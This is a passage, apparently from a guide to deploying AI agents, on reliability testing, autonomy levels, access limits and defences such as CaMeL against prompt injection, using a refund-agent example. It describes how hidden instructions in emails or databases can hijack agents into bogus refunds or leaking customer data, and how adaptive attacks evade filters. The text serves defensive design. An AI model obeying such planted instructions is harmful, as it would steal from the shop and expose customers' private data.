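Agents with the same average success rate can also warrant different levels of autonomy. Suppose one agent succeeds 90% of the time on every kind of email, while another always succeeds on nine kinds out of ten and always fails on the tenth. Both average 90%, but their average $\text{pass}^8$ is 43% for the first and 90% for the second. The shop could send the tenth kind of email to staff and let the second agent handle the rest alone. With the first agent, it wouldn't know which emails to send to staff. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks this way, into those an agent solves on every run, on some runs, or never. Tasks solved on only some runs are the most troublesome, so the shop should learn which of its emails belong in that group before it grants any autonomy.

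An agent's runs can agree perfectly and still be wrong. If the agent has misread the shop's 14-day refund window as 30 days, it will approve a late claim every time, and a majority vote over three runs won't help. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical reasoning over patient records, therefore separates agreement on the right answer from agreement on a wrong one.

Repeating the same email also leaves out the variety of real traffic. Rabanser and colleagues rerun tasks with tool timeouts, reordered data fields and reworded requests, and divide the new success rate by the original one. They also ask the agent how confident it is, and compare every success with every failure to count how often the success had the higher confidence. The agent's confidence can help decide which cases go to staff if that share is high on the shop's own emails, but not if it is near half.

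### Bounding the failure rate

Suppose the agent handles 300 test refunds without a mistake. Its failure rate isn't necessarily zero, but it probably isn't 5% either. If the true rate is $q$, the chance of $n$ clean runs in a row is $(1-q)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for $q$ gives

$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. This is the rule of three. With no failures in 300 runs, the team can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. To bring the bound down to 0.1%, it needs 3,000 clean runs. The confidence refers to the test, in that an agent with a failure rate above 1% would get through 300 runs cleanly less than 5% of the time.

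The shop issues 2,000 refunds a month, so 3,000 runs equals six weeks of real cases. Each two-minute check costs $1, so the 300-run test costs $300 and the 3,000-run test costs $3,000.

Requiring a perfect score often rejects good agents. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.3%, well below a 1% target, would complete 300 runs without a failure only about 41% of the time. A longer test that allows a few failures rejects fewer good agents. With up to 4 failures in 1,000 runs, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is still just under 1%, and the same agent would pass about 82% of the time. The extra 700 checks cost $700, which is cheap if the alternative is rejecting a good agent.

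The 95% confidence bound is valid only if the test emails are sampled properly. Thirty emails run ten times each are not 300 independent cases, because the agent may fail the same email all ten times. The test emails also have to resemble the ones the agent will receive throughout the year. If a team keeps adjusting the agent and retesting until it gets a run with no failures, it can no longer claim 95% confidence, because enough attempts will eventually produce such a run by luck. The bound also doesn't cover attacks, because it is based only on accidental errors.

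*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting the minimum acceptable results before the test runs begin, so that the team can't lower them afterwards to match the agent's results. It also keeps the results for each measure separate, and suggests more runs where results vary or mistakes have greater consequences.

No practical number of test runs can show that the worst failures are rare enough. Rabanser and colleagues cite an industrial safety standard whose strictest level requires a probability of dangerous failure below 1 in 100,000. Showing this by the rule of three would take 300,000 refunds without a dangerous failure, or twelve and a half years of the shop's business. The shop therefore has to rely on its hard limits on refunds, rather than on testing, to protect against failures that rare.

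### Setting the step limit

The compounding formula gives a starting value for the number of steps an agent may take before a person steps in. To keep overall success at or above $R$,

$$n \le \frac{\ln R}{\ln p}.$$

At 99% per step, a target of 90% allows 10 steps and a target of 95% allows 5.

The formula assumes independence, so the shop should then correct the number using its own records. Suppose 95% of the successful kettle runs finish within 11 tool calls, while half the runs that go past 15 end in a mistake. A limit of 12 would cut off very few good runs and most of the bad ones. A long run often means the agent is stuck, and a stuck agent is more likely to try something odd, such as the two $160 refunds in the first section.

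When the agent reaches its limit, it should hand the case to a person with a list of what it has already done. If it just stops, a colleague may issue a second refund without knowing about the first.

A step limit controls how long an agent can run, and so also limits what a runaway task can cost. It does little to limit damage, since an agent can pay a thief in a single step. The shop therefore also needs a separate limit on actions that are hard to undo, such as one refund per order.

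### Error budgets and widening in stages

An error budget is the number of failures a team agrees in advance to tolerate over a period. The idea comes from site reliability engineering, the discipline of keeping online services running. While some of the budget remains, engineers may take risks such as releasing new features. Once they have used it up, they stop taking those risks and fix problems. A team can use an error budget to govern an agent's autonomy in the same way.

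If the shop requires 99% of its 2,000 monthly refunds to be right, its limit is 20 wrong refunds a month. An agent with a true error rate of exactly 1% would still exceed that limit in about 44% of months by chance. The shop should therefore want an agent with a lower error rate. At a true rate of 0.6%, the agent would exceed the limit in only about 1% of months.

Complaints undercount errors because customers report refunds that are too small but not ones that are too large. The shop could instead pay someone $200 a month to check 200 random refunds. But if that sample contains 2 errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1% to 3.6%, so the shop would need several months of samples to tell a good agent from a mediocre one.

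Here is one possible plan for the shop, with invented thresholds. It ends at the policy that the previous section arrived at.

| Stage | What the agent does alone | Evidence needed to move up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looks up records and drafts refunds, while a person issues every one | At most 4 wrong drafts in 1,000 refunds of $25 or less |
| 2 | Issues refunds of up to $25 | At most 4 wrong in 1,000 drafts between $25 and $100, and three months within budget |
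| 3 | Issues refunds of up to $100, with a daily limit of $5,000 | None, since this is the agreed maximum |

The evidence for each increase in autonomy comes from the cases the agent is about to take over. A thousand good decisions about $20 refunds would show little about how it handles $90 ones, which involve different products and attract more determined fraudsters. At stage 1, the reviewer may also simply agree with the agent's draft, so for part of the sample, the reviewer should decide the case before seeing the draft.

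Autonomy should narrow faster than it widens, because narrowing it late can do much more harm than widening it late, which only takes up some staff time. When the agent exceeds its budget, the shop should move it down a stage while someone finds out why. If the agent breaks a hard constraint even once, such as by sending a reply that contains another customer's address or falling for a prompt injection, the shop should move it down without waiting for the budget to run out.

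An agent should also return to an earlier stage when its model changes, even if the new model appears better. Pan and colleagues found that teams fit their prompts and tests so closely to one model's behaviour that a newer model can break the agent, so some teams keep old models running beside new ones. To compare two versions, *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* counts the successful runs of each task under each version and applies a paired Wilcoxon signed-rank test. This can detect a task's improvement from one success to two, which a count of tasks that succeed on every run would miss.

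### Published scales of autonomy

Scales of autonomy are much older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remotely controlling undersea vehicles. For AI agents, it adopts the five-level scale from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), whose levels are named after the user's role.

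1. As an operator, the user directs everything and the agent acts on command.
2. As a collaborator, the user plans and works alongside the agent.
3. As a consultant, the user offers expertise and preferences while the agent leads.
4. As an approver, the user mainly gives or withholds permission.
5. As an observer, the user can only watch.

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision that need not follow from the agent's capability. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), written from inside a large enterprise, applies this idea using two separate scales, one for what an agent can do and one for what the company allows it to do. The capability rating informs the permission level but doesn't determine it, so the company could restrict a very capable agent to a low level of autonomy where mistakes would be expensive.

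The second approach is more useful to someone who has to approve a deployment, because it shows the gap between what an agent can do and what it is allowed to do. The first is better for designing the product, since each level describes what the user will be doing. Neither approach helps much with the evidence. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) points out that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, which measure how well an agent performs rather than how independently it works.

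A single autonomy level would also misdescribe the shop's agent. At stage 3, staff are observers for notes and small refunds, approvers for refunds above $100, and operators if anyone needs to email the whole customer list. Assigning a level to each action is therefore more informative than assigning one to the whole agent.

### How much autonomy deployed agents get

Pan and colleagues studied how working agents are built. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed development teams for 20 case studies, 14 of systems in full production and 6 of pilots. They also collected 306 valid responses to an online survey and kept the 86 that described systems in production or pilot use. Every question was optional, so the number of answers varies a lot by question.

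Of the 60 people who answered the question about steps, 68% said their agent runs at most 10 steps before a person intervenes, and 47% said fewer than 5. Most teams in the case studies also limited their agents' autonomy, with 16 of the 20 using structured workflows. Only one let its agent explore freely. That agent migrated code to newer versions of a data-processing system, and it worked in a sandbox, where automated tests checked the results.

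Prototypes and research systems in the survey ran for more steps than deployed ones. Pan and colleagues take this as a sign that teams reduce autonomy on the way to production. That is plausible, but the survey compared different systems at one time and didn't follow any from prototype to launch, so the difference may instead arise because the more ambitious prototypes never launch.

Most of these agents don't need to respond quickly. Of 53 respondents, 66% tolerate response times of minutes or longer. The agent usually replaces work that would take a person hours, and interviewees reported that agents taking minutes were still ten times faster than people. Fifteen of the 20 cases can run in the background, and some teams process requests in hourly or overnight batches. This leaves time for a second check, a retry or a person's opinion, which eases the conflict between speed and reliability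 for many agents.

Voice agents are the exception. The two teams that build them named delay as their main challenge, because callers expect answers at the speed of conversation. If the shop took refund requests by phone, it couldn't leave the customer in silence for two minutes while someone reviewed the case. It could have the voice agent take the details and then settle the refund after the call, which would keep the review but delay the customer's answer. Another team that Pan and colleagues interviewed reduced delay by preparing a database of common requests and the tool calls that answer them. Their agent matches each new request to the nearest entry, so it is faster but has fewer decisions to make.

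Few of the teams could have followed the procedure above. In three-quarters of the case studies, the team had no benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with expected outputs) and relied on user feedback, live comparisons and monitoring. Among 31 survey respondents, 74% used people to judge the agent's output and 52% used a language model. Some of the interviewed teams set their step limits by rule of thumb. A low limit is sensible for a team that doesn't know its agent's failure rate, so some of these limits may reflect missing measurements more than unreliable agents.

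Pan and colleagues found participants through professional networks, events and an online course, many of them connected with Berkeley, and most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. They offer the results as evidence of how practitioners work, not as "fixed prevalence estimates". Even if the 60 answers about steps had come from a random sample, the 68% would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way. The study looked only at systems that had reached users, so it can't show that short step limits made them succeed, because failed agents might have had the same limits. The models that teams named, such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, are now several generations old.

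### Whether agents could handle more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reaches a rather different conclusion, based on Claude Code sessions and a sample of 998,481 tool calls made through the company's public API.

In Claude Code, the agent worked on its own for a median of about 45 seconds per turn, measured from when it started working to when it stopped. The change was in the longest turns. The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat.

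Users also supervised the agent differently as they gained experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Interruptions rose as well, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among experienced ones. Anthropic attributes this to beginners approving each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The agent also limited its own autonomy by stopping to ask for clarification, and did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

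In the sample of tool calls, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. Anthropic concludes that models could handle more autonomy than they get, which it calls a "deployment overhang", and gives three main arguments. The longest turns grew smoothly instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests that existing models had unused capacity. Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The research organisation METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours.

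Anthropic sells the product, and customers who grant it more autonomy will probably use it more. Claude also produced the ratings of risk, autonomy, complexity and success, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand. That doesn't make the ratings wrong, but Claude sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, which weakens the company's conclusion. If people were involved in fewer than 73% of calls, agents already have more autonomy than the figures suggest, and the overhang is smaller.

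The comparison with METR's estimate is the weakest of the arguments. A 50% success rate is far too low for an agent to work alone. If failures arrive at a constant rate, as in the compounding formula, a model that succeeds half the time on five-hour tasks succeeds 90% of the time on tasks of about 46 minutes, and 99% of the time on tasks of about 4 minutes. Anthropic itself warns that the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, because METR measures how long a task would take a person and Anthropic measures how long the agent runs. Even so, the apparent surplus shrinks quickly once a user wants better than even odds.

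The smooth growth in the longest turns has other possible explanations, several of which Anthropic lists. Users may have attempted more ambitious projects, the product kept improving, and the mix of users was changing. The rise in automatic approval also has another possible explanation, since the people who reach 750 sessions are those who liked the tool enough to stay.

The results from Anthropic's staff are more persuasive, because success and independence rose together. But these are expert users of their own company's product, and Claude judged whether they had succeeded. The later *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) covered about 400,000 sessions from a much wider group. By its strictest measure, a session succeeded only if it was judged successful and left some hard evidence, such as passing tests. On that measure, 15% of sessions succeeded when the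 user seemed to be a novice at the task, and 28% to 33% when the user had at least intermediate knowledge. Many of the other sessions may have gone well without leaving such evidence, and over 90% of those with more knowledgeable users were at least partly successful. But people still made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, so the agent succeeded with a good deal of steering.

Outside evidence is less encouraging. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton measured similarly slow progress in reliability across all the leading developers. If that pattern has continued with newer models, a rising capability score is a poor reason to give an agent more autonomy.

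Coding mistakes are also unusually easy to catch and fix, as Anthropic acknowledges. A programmer can run the tests and undo a bad change. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls in the sample, which helps explain why so few actions were irreversible. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer. The shop's agent emails the customer in almost every case, so the 0.8% figure can't be used to estimate the shop's risk.

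The claim of an overhang is therefore believable for experienced programmers who watch the agent and can test its work. Neither study provides much support for extending the claim to an agent that pays out money to strangers. Pan and colleagues show that cautious limits are common among working systems, but not that they are necessary. Many of the users Anthropic studied relaxed their limits, but the study did not observe what happened to the work afterwards.

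The shop could answer the question for its own agent by randomly assigning emails to a limit of 10 or 20 steps and having someone check the outcomes without knowing which limit applied. To have a good chance of noticing a rise in the error rate from 1% to 2%, it would need about 2,300 emails in each group. Checking them all at $1 each would cost $4,600, more than four times what the agent's ordinary mistakes cost in a month. A small shop may reasonably keep the lower limit without running the experiment.

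## Limiting what the agent can reach

A team can give an agent more autonomy because it has handled ordinary cases well, but that record is poor evidence of how it will handle an attack nobody has tried yet. Access limits don't depend on that record. If the shop's agent has no tool that opens the payroll, no email can make it disclose a salary, even if the email completely fools the model. OpenAI advises companies that authorization controls must stay effective when agents are mistaken or misaligned. Withholding a tool meets that standard whether the agent is attacked, makes an honest mistake or acts overeagerly.

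If a shop removes a tool from its agent, the agent may be unable to handle an honest customer's request that needs it. Removing access that the agent never needed has almost no effect on its work. The strictest designs keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions, and in tests from 2026 they lowered the share of tasks completed by roughly 13 to 51 percentage points.

### Least privilege and short-lived credentials

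Least privilege means giving the agent only the access its task requires. The principle dates from a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder on protecting information in computers. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) apply it to agents in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*. They write that if an action needs extra rights, the system should withdraw them as soon as the action ends. They combine least privilege with complete mediation, under which software checks every access, not just the first.

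The shop can limit what its agent can reach by giving it credentials that cover only the case at hand. When an email arrives, ordinary software identifies the customer and issues a credential, a digital pass that the database checks on every call. This credential opens only that customer's orders and expires after 15 minutes. A second credential, valid for a single refund, is created only when the case reaches the refund step. If the agent confuses two customers called Smith, it gets an error message instead of the wrong record. Giving the agent one database password and one payment key, both valid for a year, would be more convenient, but anyone who hijacked the agent could then read every customer's record.

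The software that issues credentials has to run outside the agent, because if the model could request credentials for any customer, an attacker could prompt it to do so. The software also has to identify customers by something hard to fake. Anyone can type a stranger's address into the "From" line of an email, so the shop would need to authenticate the message or ask the customer to sign in.

Zhang and colleagues also limit how long an attack can last. In their design, a permanent agent holds the user's profile and has no direct contact with outside services. It hands each task to a temporary agent, along with only the data that a filter selects as necessary. The system deletes the temporary agent when the task ends. The shop could start a fresh agent for every email, so that text planted in one email has no effect on later refunds.

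These limits cause problems in unusual cases. If a customer orders from her work address and complains from her home address, the agent can't see her order, so she must sign in or wait for staff. The agent's access also tends to expand again as a team adds features. Jin and colleagues list plugins and outside tool servers as a separate threat because each one can give an agent more abilities than its user expected. The shop should therefore review everything the agent can reach whenever it adds a tool.

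### Narrow tools and sandboxes

An attacker may influence any detail that the model fills in. A refund tool that takes an account number and an amount lets the model choose both. The shop could instead build one that takes only an order number, looks up the price and refunds the card that the customer used. Planted text could then no longer make the agent send money to a stranger. An attacker would need a real order to get anything, though he might still get a refund and keep the goods. A reply tool that has no recipient field and always answers the person who wrote in would prevent the agent from emailing anyone else.

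Some jobs need a general tool, such as a web browser or a way to run code. A sandbox limits what such a tool can reach. For example, customers send the shop photographs and PDF receipts, and the software that opens these files may have flaws. The shop could open them in a sandbox with no network connection and no customer data, and copy out only the text. This protects the shop's computers but not the model, because the copied text may still contain planted instructions.

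What a sandbox contains matters as much as how well it isolates the tool. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes a research assistant that browses the web in a sandbox with no saved logins, so a malicious page has no account to misuse. A developer would lose most of that protection by copying his own browser profile into the sandbox, and some of it by allowing network access to even one trusted site that accepts uploads, since data could leave through that site.

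### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Capabilities that are fairly safe separately can be dangerous together. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, identifies three that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. The attacker puts instructions in the untrusted content, and the agent follows them, fetching the private data and sending it to the attacker. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers demonstrated this attack between 2023 and 2025. The vendors usually fixed the problem by blocking the route for sending data out. He warns that users who connect tools from several sources can recreate the combination themselves, and that no vendor can then protect them.

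The trifecta concerns stolen data, so it doesn't cover refund fraud, in which the shop may lose money without disclosing anything. Meta starts from Willison's idea and widens it. Under its Rule of Two, an agent may have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it changes state or communicates externally

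An agent that needs all three should have human supervision or another reliable check. A session here means a run that starts with nothing from earlier work in the model's input.

The shop's agent has all three properties, and dropping any one of them is painful. The figures below are illustrative.

| Property the shop drops | New arrangement | What the shop loses |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | The agent handles only messages from staff | Nearly all of the 10,000 customer emails |
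| Sensitive systems and private data | The agent cannot open orders or issue refunds | Every refund, though it can still answer general questions |
| Changing state and communicating | The agent drafts, and a person approves every reply | About 333 hours of review a month, or $10,000 |

Splitting the work between sessions gives up less. Meta lets an agent change its permissions partway through if the change can't be reversed. For example, an agent could search the web, then lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The shop could have one session read only the email and output only an order number and a reason code from a fixed list. After software checks those two fields, another session opens the order and issues the refund without receiving the email. Nothing else may pass between the sessions, because even a free-text summary could carry the attacker's instructions.

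The Rule of Two is easy to apply in a design meeting, but it is coarse, since adding a note to a customer's record and deleting the record both count as changing state. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't address an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, and that a person may approve a dangerous action without checking it. The rule is most useful for identifying designs that need stronger safeguards.

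### Design patterns against prompt injection

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, set a stricter standard. Once an agent has taken in untrusted input, the system must make it impossible for that input to trigger a consequential action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can meet this standard while both the agent and its defences rely on the current kind of language model. They therefore describe six design patterns for agents that can do useful work but cannot perform arbitrary tasks.

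| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never receives the results | The agent cannot react to what it finds |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it processes untrusted data | Planted text can still change what goes into a call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model with no tools examines each document and returns something simple, such as yes or no | A malicious document can still produce a wrong answer about itself |
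| Dual LLM | A privileged model plans and calls tools, while a quarantined model with no tools processes untrusted text | The planning model cannot adapt to the text |
| Code-then-execute | The privileged model writes a complete program, which can call quarantined models | Planted text can still change the data that the program handles |
| Context minimization | Software removes the user's request from the model's input before the model writes its answer | The answer cannot take up details of the request |

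For a customer service chatbot, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest the action selector and context minimization patterns. An action selector would suit emails asking where a parcel is, because the agent only has to send a tracking link. It couldn't decide whether to give a refund, because that depends on the order record.

Plan-then-execute looks more suitable. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025), a guide to the pattern, stresses that the agent finishes the plan in a trusted state and that nothing may change it afterwards. Li and colleagues built ACE on the same idea, and it also isolates the apps from one another while the plan runs.

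But all these designs assume that the user making the request is trustworthy, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that plan-then-execute doesn't stop an injection in the request itself. The shop's requests come from strangers, so if the agent bases its plan on the email, an attacker can help write the plan. The shop therefore has to act as the user. Its standing instruction might be "Decide this refund claim under our policy", with the email supplied only as data. This is the fixed workflow of the previous section, except that a quarantined model now processes the email.

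### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, introduced in 2025, is the best-known code-then-execute system. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes its parts. A privileged model writes a Python program from the user's instruction and the tool descriptions. When the program needs to interpret untrusted text, it calls a quarantined model. A special interpreter runs the program, records which sources each value came from, and checks every tool call against the operator's policies. One policy might forbid sending private data to anyone who lacks permission to see it.

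The separation provides what Peters-Gill and colleagues call control-flow integrity. A control-flow plan is a program that fixes which tools run, and in what order, for every possible set of results. An agent has control-flow integrity if it always follows a plan that depends only on trusted information. Untrusted data can determine which existing branch the program takes, but it can't add a new one.

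### One malicious email, step by step

In this illustration, a customer who bought a $45 kettle writes that it arrived broken. Hidden text in the email contains instructions to refund $200 to a different card and to include another customer's address in the reply. The shop already has a program for such claims:

```
claim = quarantined_model(email, "order number, reason code")
order = find_order(claim.order_number, customer=sender)
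past  = find_refunds(customer=sender)

if order.found and claim.reason == "broken" and past.count == 0:
    issue_refund(order)
    send_reply(sender, "refund issued")
else:
    pass_to_staff(email)
```

1. The quarantined model processes the whole email, including the hidden text. Assume the worst, that the hidden text takes complete control of it. The model has no tools, so it can only return a bad answer.
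2. The interpreter accepts an order number and a reason code from a list. If the model returns anything else, the case goes to staff.
3. The program looks up the order under the sender's own account. No line in the program fetches another customer's address, and the email can't add one.
4. If the conditions hold, the refund tool pays $45 to the original card. It has no field for another amount or another card.
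5. The customer receives a standard reply.

The attacker can therefore get $45 at most, and could have got the same amount by openly claiming that an undamaged kettle was damaged. CaMeL doesn't make the agent any better at recognising a false claim. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses such designs formally and finds the same limit. An injection can't add a call, but it can make an answer wrong, and the plan then uses that answer.

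The design becomes harder to secure if the shop wants friendlier replies. Suppose the quarantined model drafts each reply from the email and the customer's record, and the record includes an internal note about suspected fraud. Hidden text in the email could then get the note into the reply without changing any tool calls. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* works through a similar example. CaMeL can prevent the leak because it tracks where data came from, so a draft based on the note inherits the note's restrictions and the policy blocks it. But the policy would also block harmless drafts based on the same record, so the shop would do better to withhold the note from the drafting model.

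Tracking data doesn't catch every leak. If the program chose between two standard replies based on the fraud note, a customer could work out what was in the note from the reply she received, even though neither reply quotes it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* shows that tags that follow data but ignore branches miss this kind of leak. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in CaMeL's interpreter, which can leave a value marked as trusted when it depends on an untrusted condition.

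Dividing the work among several agents creates another vulnerability. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent queried a database of job applicants, another coordinated the work and a third sent messages. CaMeL protected each agent separately, but the coordinating agent put text from the database into its instruction to the messaging agent, which treated the whole instruction as trusted. Text planted in the database then made the messaging agent email the applicants' details to an outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by giving the agents one channel for instructions and another for data, with an interpreter that keeps tool results out of the instructions. The shop would face the same problem if its refund agent passed cases to a warehouse agent in ordinary sentences.

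### What these designs cost in completed tasks

The fixed attacks in AgentDojo, the 2024 benchmark from the first section, are now too weak to test the strongest models. Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted the benchmark for several cooperating agents and ran 949 attack cases on each of five models. With no special defence, attacks succeeded in 36.1% of cases against GPT-4.1 and 24.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but in only 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5. With CaMeL on each agent, no model's rate exceeded 0.5%, and the separate data channel reduced every model's rate to zero.

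On 112 tasks that agents could complete from AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. The separate channel lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. These figures cover only the separation of planning from data, because all policies on data use were switched off. Those policies could block further tasks.

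Most of the failures occurred because the agent had to write its program before it had any results. An ordinary agent that discovers it needs another lookup can make one, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program anticipated the need, so a defence against attackers can make an agent less reliable. Sometimes a helper agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates instead, and the program carried on. In the shop, a similar failure would be a lookup that returns the customer's latest order when it can't find the one she named, followed by a refund for the wrong item.

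Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, found higher costs. They tested ten defences on five smaller or cheaper models, using 57 of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks. They also replaced the fixed attacks with adaptive ones, which a language model rewrote over six rounds knowing only whether earlier attempts had worked. These are some of their results for DeepSeek-v4-Flash:

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Adaptive attacks that succeeded |
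|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.5% | 22.6% | 16.5% |
| PIGuard (removes text that resembles an injection) | 45.6% | 0.0% | 10.5% |
| DataFilter (a model cleans tool results) | 91.2% | 2.3% | 14.7% |
| Progent (limits tool calls to those the request implies) | 78.9% | 2.8% | 4.6% |
| DRIFT (similar limits, plus a model that looks for conflicts with the request) | 59.6% | 1.3% | 2.8% |
| CaMeL | 38.6% | 0.8% | 0.5% |

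CaMeL gave the best protection but completed the fewest tasks. On the other four models, it lowered task completion by 25 to 40 percentage points. Each of the 57 tasks is worth nearly two points, so DataFilter's lead over no defence is a single task. Ma and colleagues ran each test once and advise against drawing conclusions from small differences.

The two estimates of how much CaMeL reduces performance probably differ because the teams tested different models. Writing a correct program in advance is hard, and Peters-Gill and colleagues found that stronger models generally lost less performance. They also added a description of each tool's output format, which the planning model needs because it can't look at a result first. Neither team is entirely neutral, since one member of the Peters-Gill team helped create CaMeL and some of the AutoDojo researchers designed ROPE, a competing defence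 that did well in their tests.

The loss in task success also varies with the kind of task. Progent lowered success by no more than 11 points on AgentDojo. On AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with more open-ended shopping, coding and household tasks, it cut GPT-4o-mini's success from 46.7% to 6.7%. Ma and colleagues didn't test CaMeL there because it would have needed extensive policies for each type of task, and AgentDyn's developers had found that agents using CaMeL completed no tasks. With ROPE, which accepts a sensitive detail only if it can trace that detail to the user, the success rate was still 43.3%.

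CaMeL also costs more to run because it increases the amount of text nearly threefold, according to *Indirect Prompt Injections*. Each call to the quarantined model adds time, although a few extra seconds matter little for email.

If task success fell by 13.4 percentage points, staff would have to handle another 1,340 emails a month, which would cost about $3,350 at an assumed five minutes each. A drop of 51 points would cost about $12,700. The shop's real cost might be well below either figure, because these benchmarks make a model write a new program for every unfamiliar request. The shop receives thousands of similar emails, so people can write and test a few programs once and reuse them. The only extra emails for staff would then be those that fit none of the programs.

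### Why fixed tests flatter a defence

PIGuard stopped every fixed attack on all five models that Ma and colleagues tested. When they let the attack adapt, the attack's success rate against GPT-4o-mini rose from zero to 28.0%. The attacks in AgentDojo have been public since 2024, and a filter can score well by recognising their style without detecting the intention behind them. Real attackers don't have to keep to that style, and they write their attacks after the shop has installed its defence.

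Willison objects on the same grounds to products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, a rate he calls "very much a failing grade" in web security. If 100 fraudulent emails reach the shop and the filter misses five, the shop immediately loses up to $1,000, and the sender learns which five worked and can reuse them.

A defence can also appear effective because the model itself resists the attacks. Fixed attacks succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 0.3% of cases with no defence installed, so any product tested on it would appear to work. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's score of zero may reflect the particular attacks in the benchmark, and the public competition described in the first section produced successful attacks on every model it included.

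Adaptive tests also have limits. In the table, adaptive attacks did worse than fixed ones when there was no defence, because the researchers required each new attack to differ from the ones it started from. A real attacker would use whichever worked better, so the higher of the two numbers is more realistic. The adaptive attacks also had only six rounds. Ma and colleagues cite a study in which attackers with full knowledge of the defence and ample resources beat most filters and prompt-based defences more than 90% of the time. That study didn't test designs like CaMeL. Rewording an attack doesn't give the quarantined model in these designs any tools, though a mistake in a policy or in the interpreter could still let an attack through.

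The wording of the user's request also made a large difference. Ma and colleagues sorted tasks by how much they left to outside content. On GPT-4o-mini with no defence, fixed attacks succeeded in 43.3% of cases when the user specified everything, 63.9% when the agent had to find details such as an amount, and 87.5% when the content determined what to do. The last group had only 24 cases, so its figure is rough. An agent told to "deal with this email" belongs in that group. A standing instruction to decide a refund claim moves the agent into the middle group, even before the shop installs any defence.

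### When people work around the limits

Limits that block too much work may leave the shop less secure. A clerk whose agent can't open a customer's second account might paste the record into a chatbot that the shop never approved. A manager tired of exceptions might give the agent full access to the database. Zhang and colleagues accept that people are likely to reject or disable security measures that burden them. They present this as a long-standing principle, not a measurement of how staff treat agents, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Li and colleagues similarly criticize IsolateGPT, the earlier system that ACE improves on, for tiring users with repeated permission requests.

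The reply is that limits can come with defaults that people find easy to live with and update. Zhang and colleagues propose software that automatically adjusts data-sharing rules using a score that weighs privacy against task success. This would save users from writing every rule by hand, but as with any weighted score, a large enough gain in task success could outweigh a serious disclosure. Their design partly guards against this with a separate firewall whose rules the software can't adjust.

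A small shop can use a simpler system in which each kind of case has its own set of permissions. A clerk who needs more can give the agent access to one extra record until the case closes, and the shop keeps a list of these grants. If clerks give the agent access to a customer's second account forty times a month, the default permissions are too narrow, and the shop should let customers link their accounts so that the agent can see both. Clerks shouldn't be able to raise the refund cap or change who receives a reply this way, however often staff ask for it.

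## Deciding which actions need approval, and from whom

Even with narrow tools and short-lived credentials, the shop's agent can issue a refund that it shouldn't. An approval gate can stop that refund, but only if the approver recognises the mistake. The shop could ask a person to approve every tool call, a plan for each job, or only the actions that could do serious damage. It could also leave most decisions to an action classifier.

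People do badly when they have to approve many small actions, because nearly all of the actions are harmless. Using a classifier avoids reviewer fatigue, but the one in Claude Code missed about 6% to 81% of dangerous actions, depending on the test. Most of the detailed evidence is about Claude Code, and much of it comes from Anthropic, which sells the product.

### Approving every action

Until August 2026, Claude Code normally asked users for approval before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the agent's plans. In March, the company had reported a 93% approval rate for the prompts. Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many people approve by reflex. This is approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each request as requests pile up.

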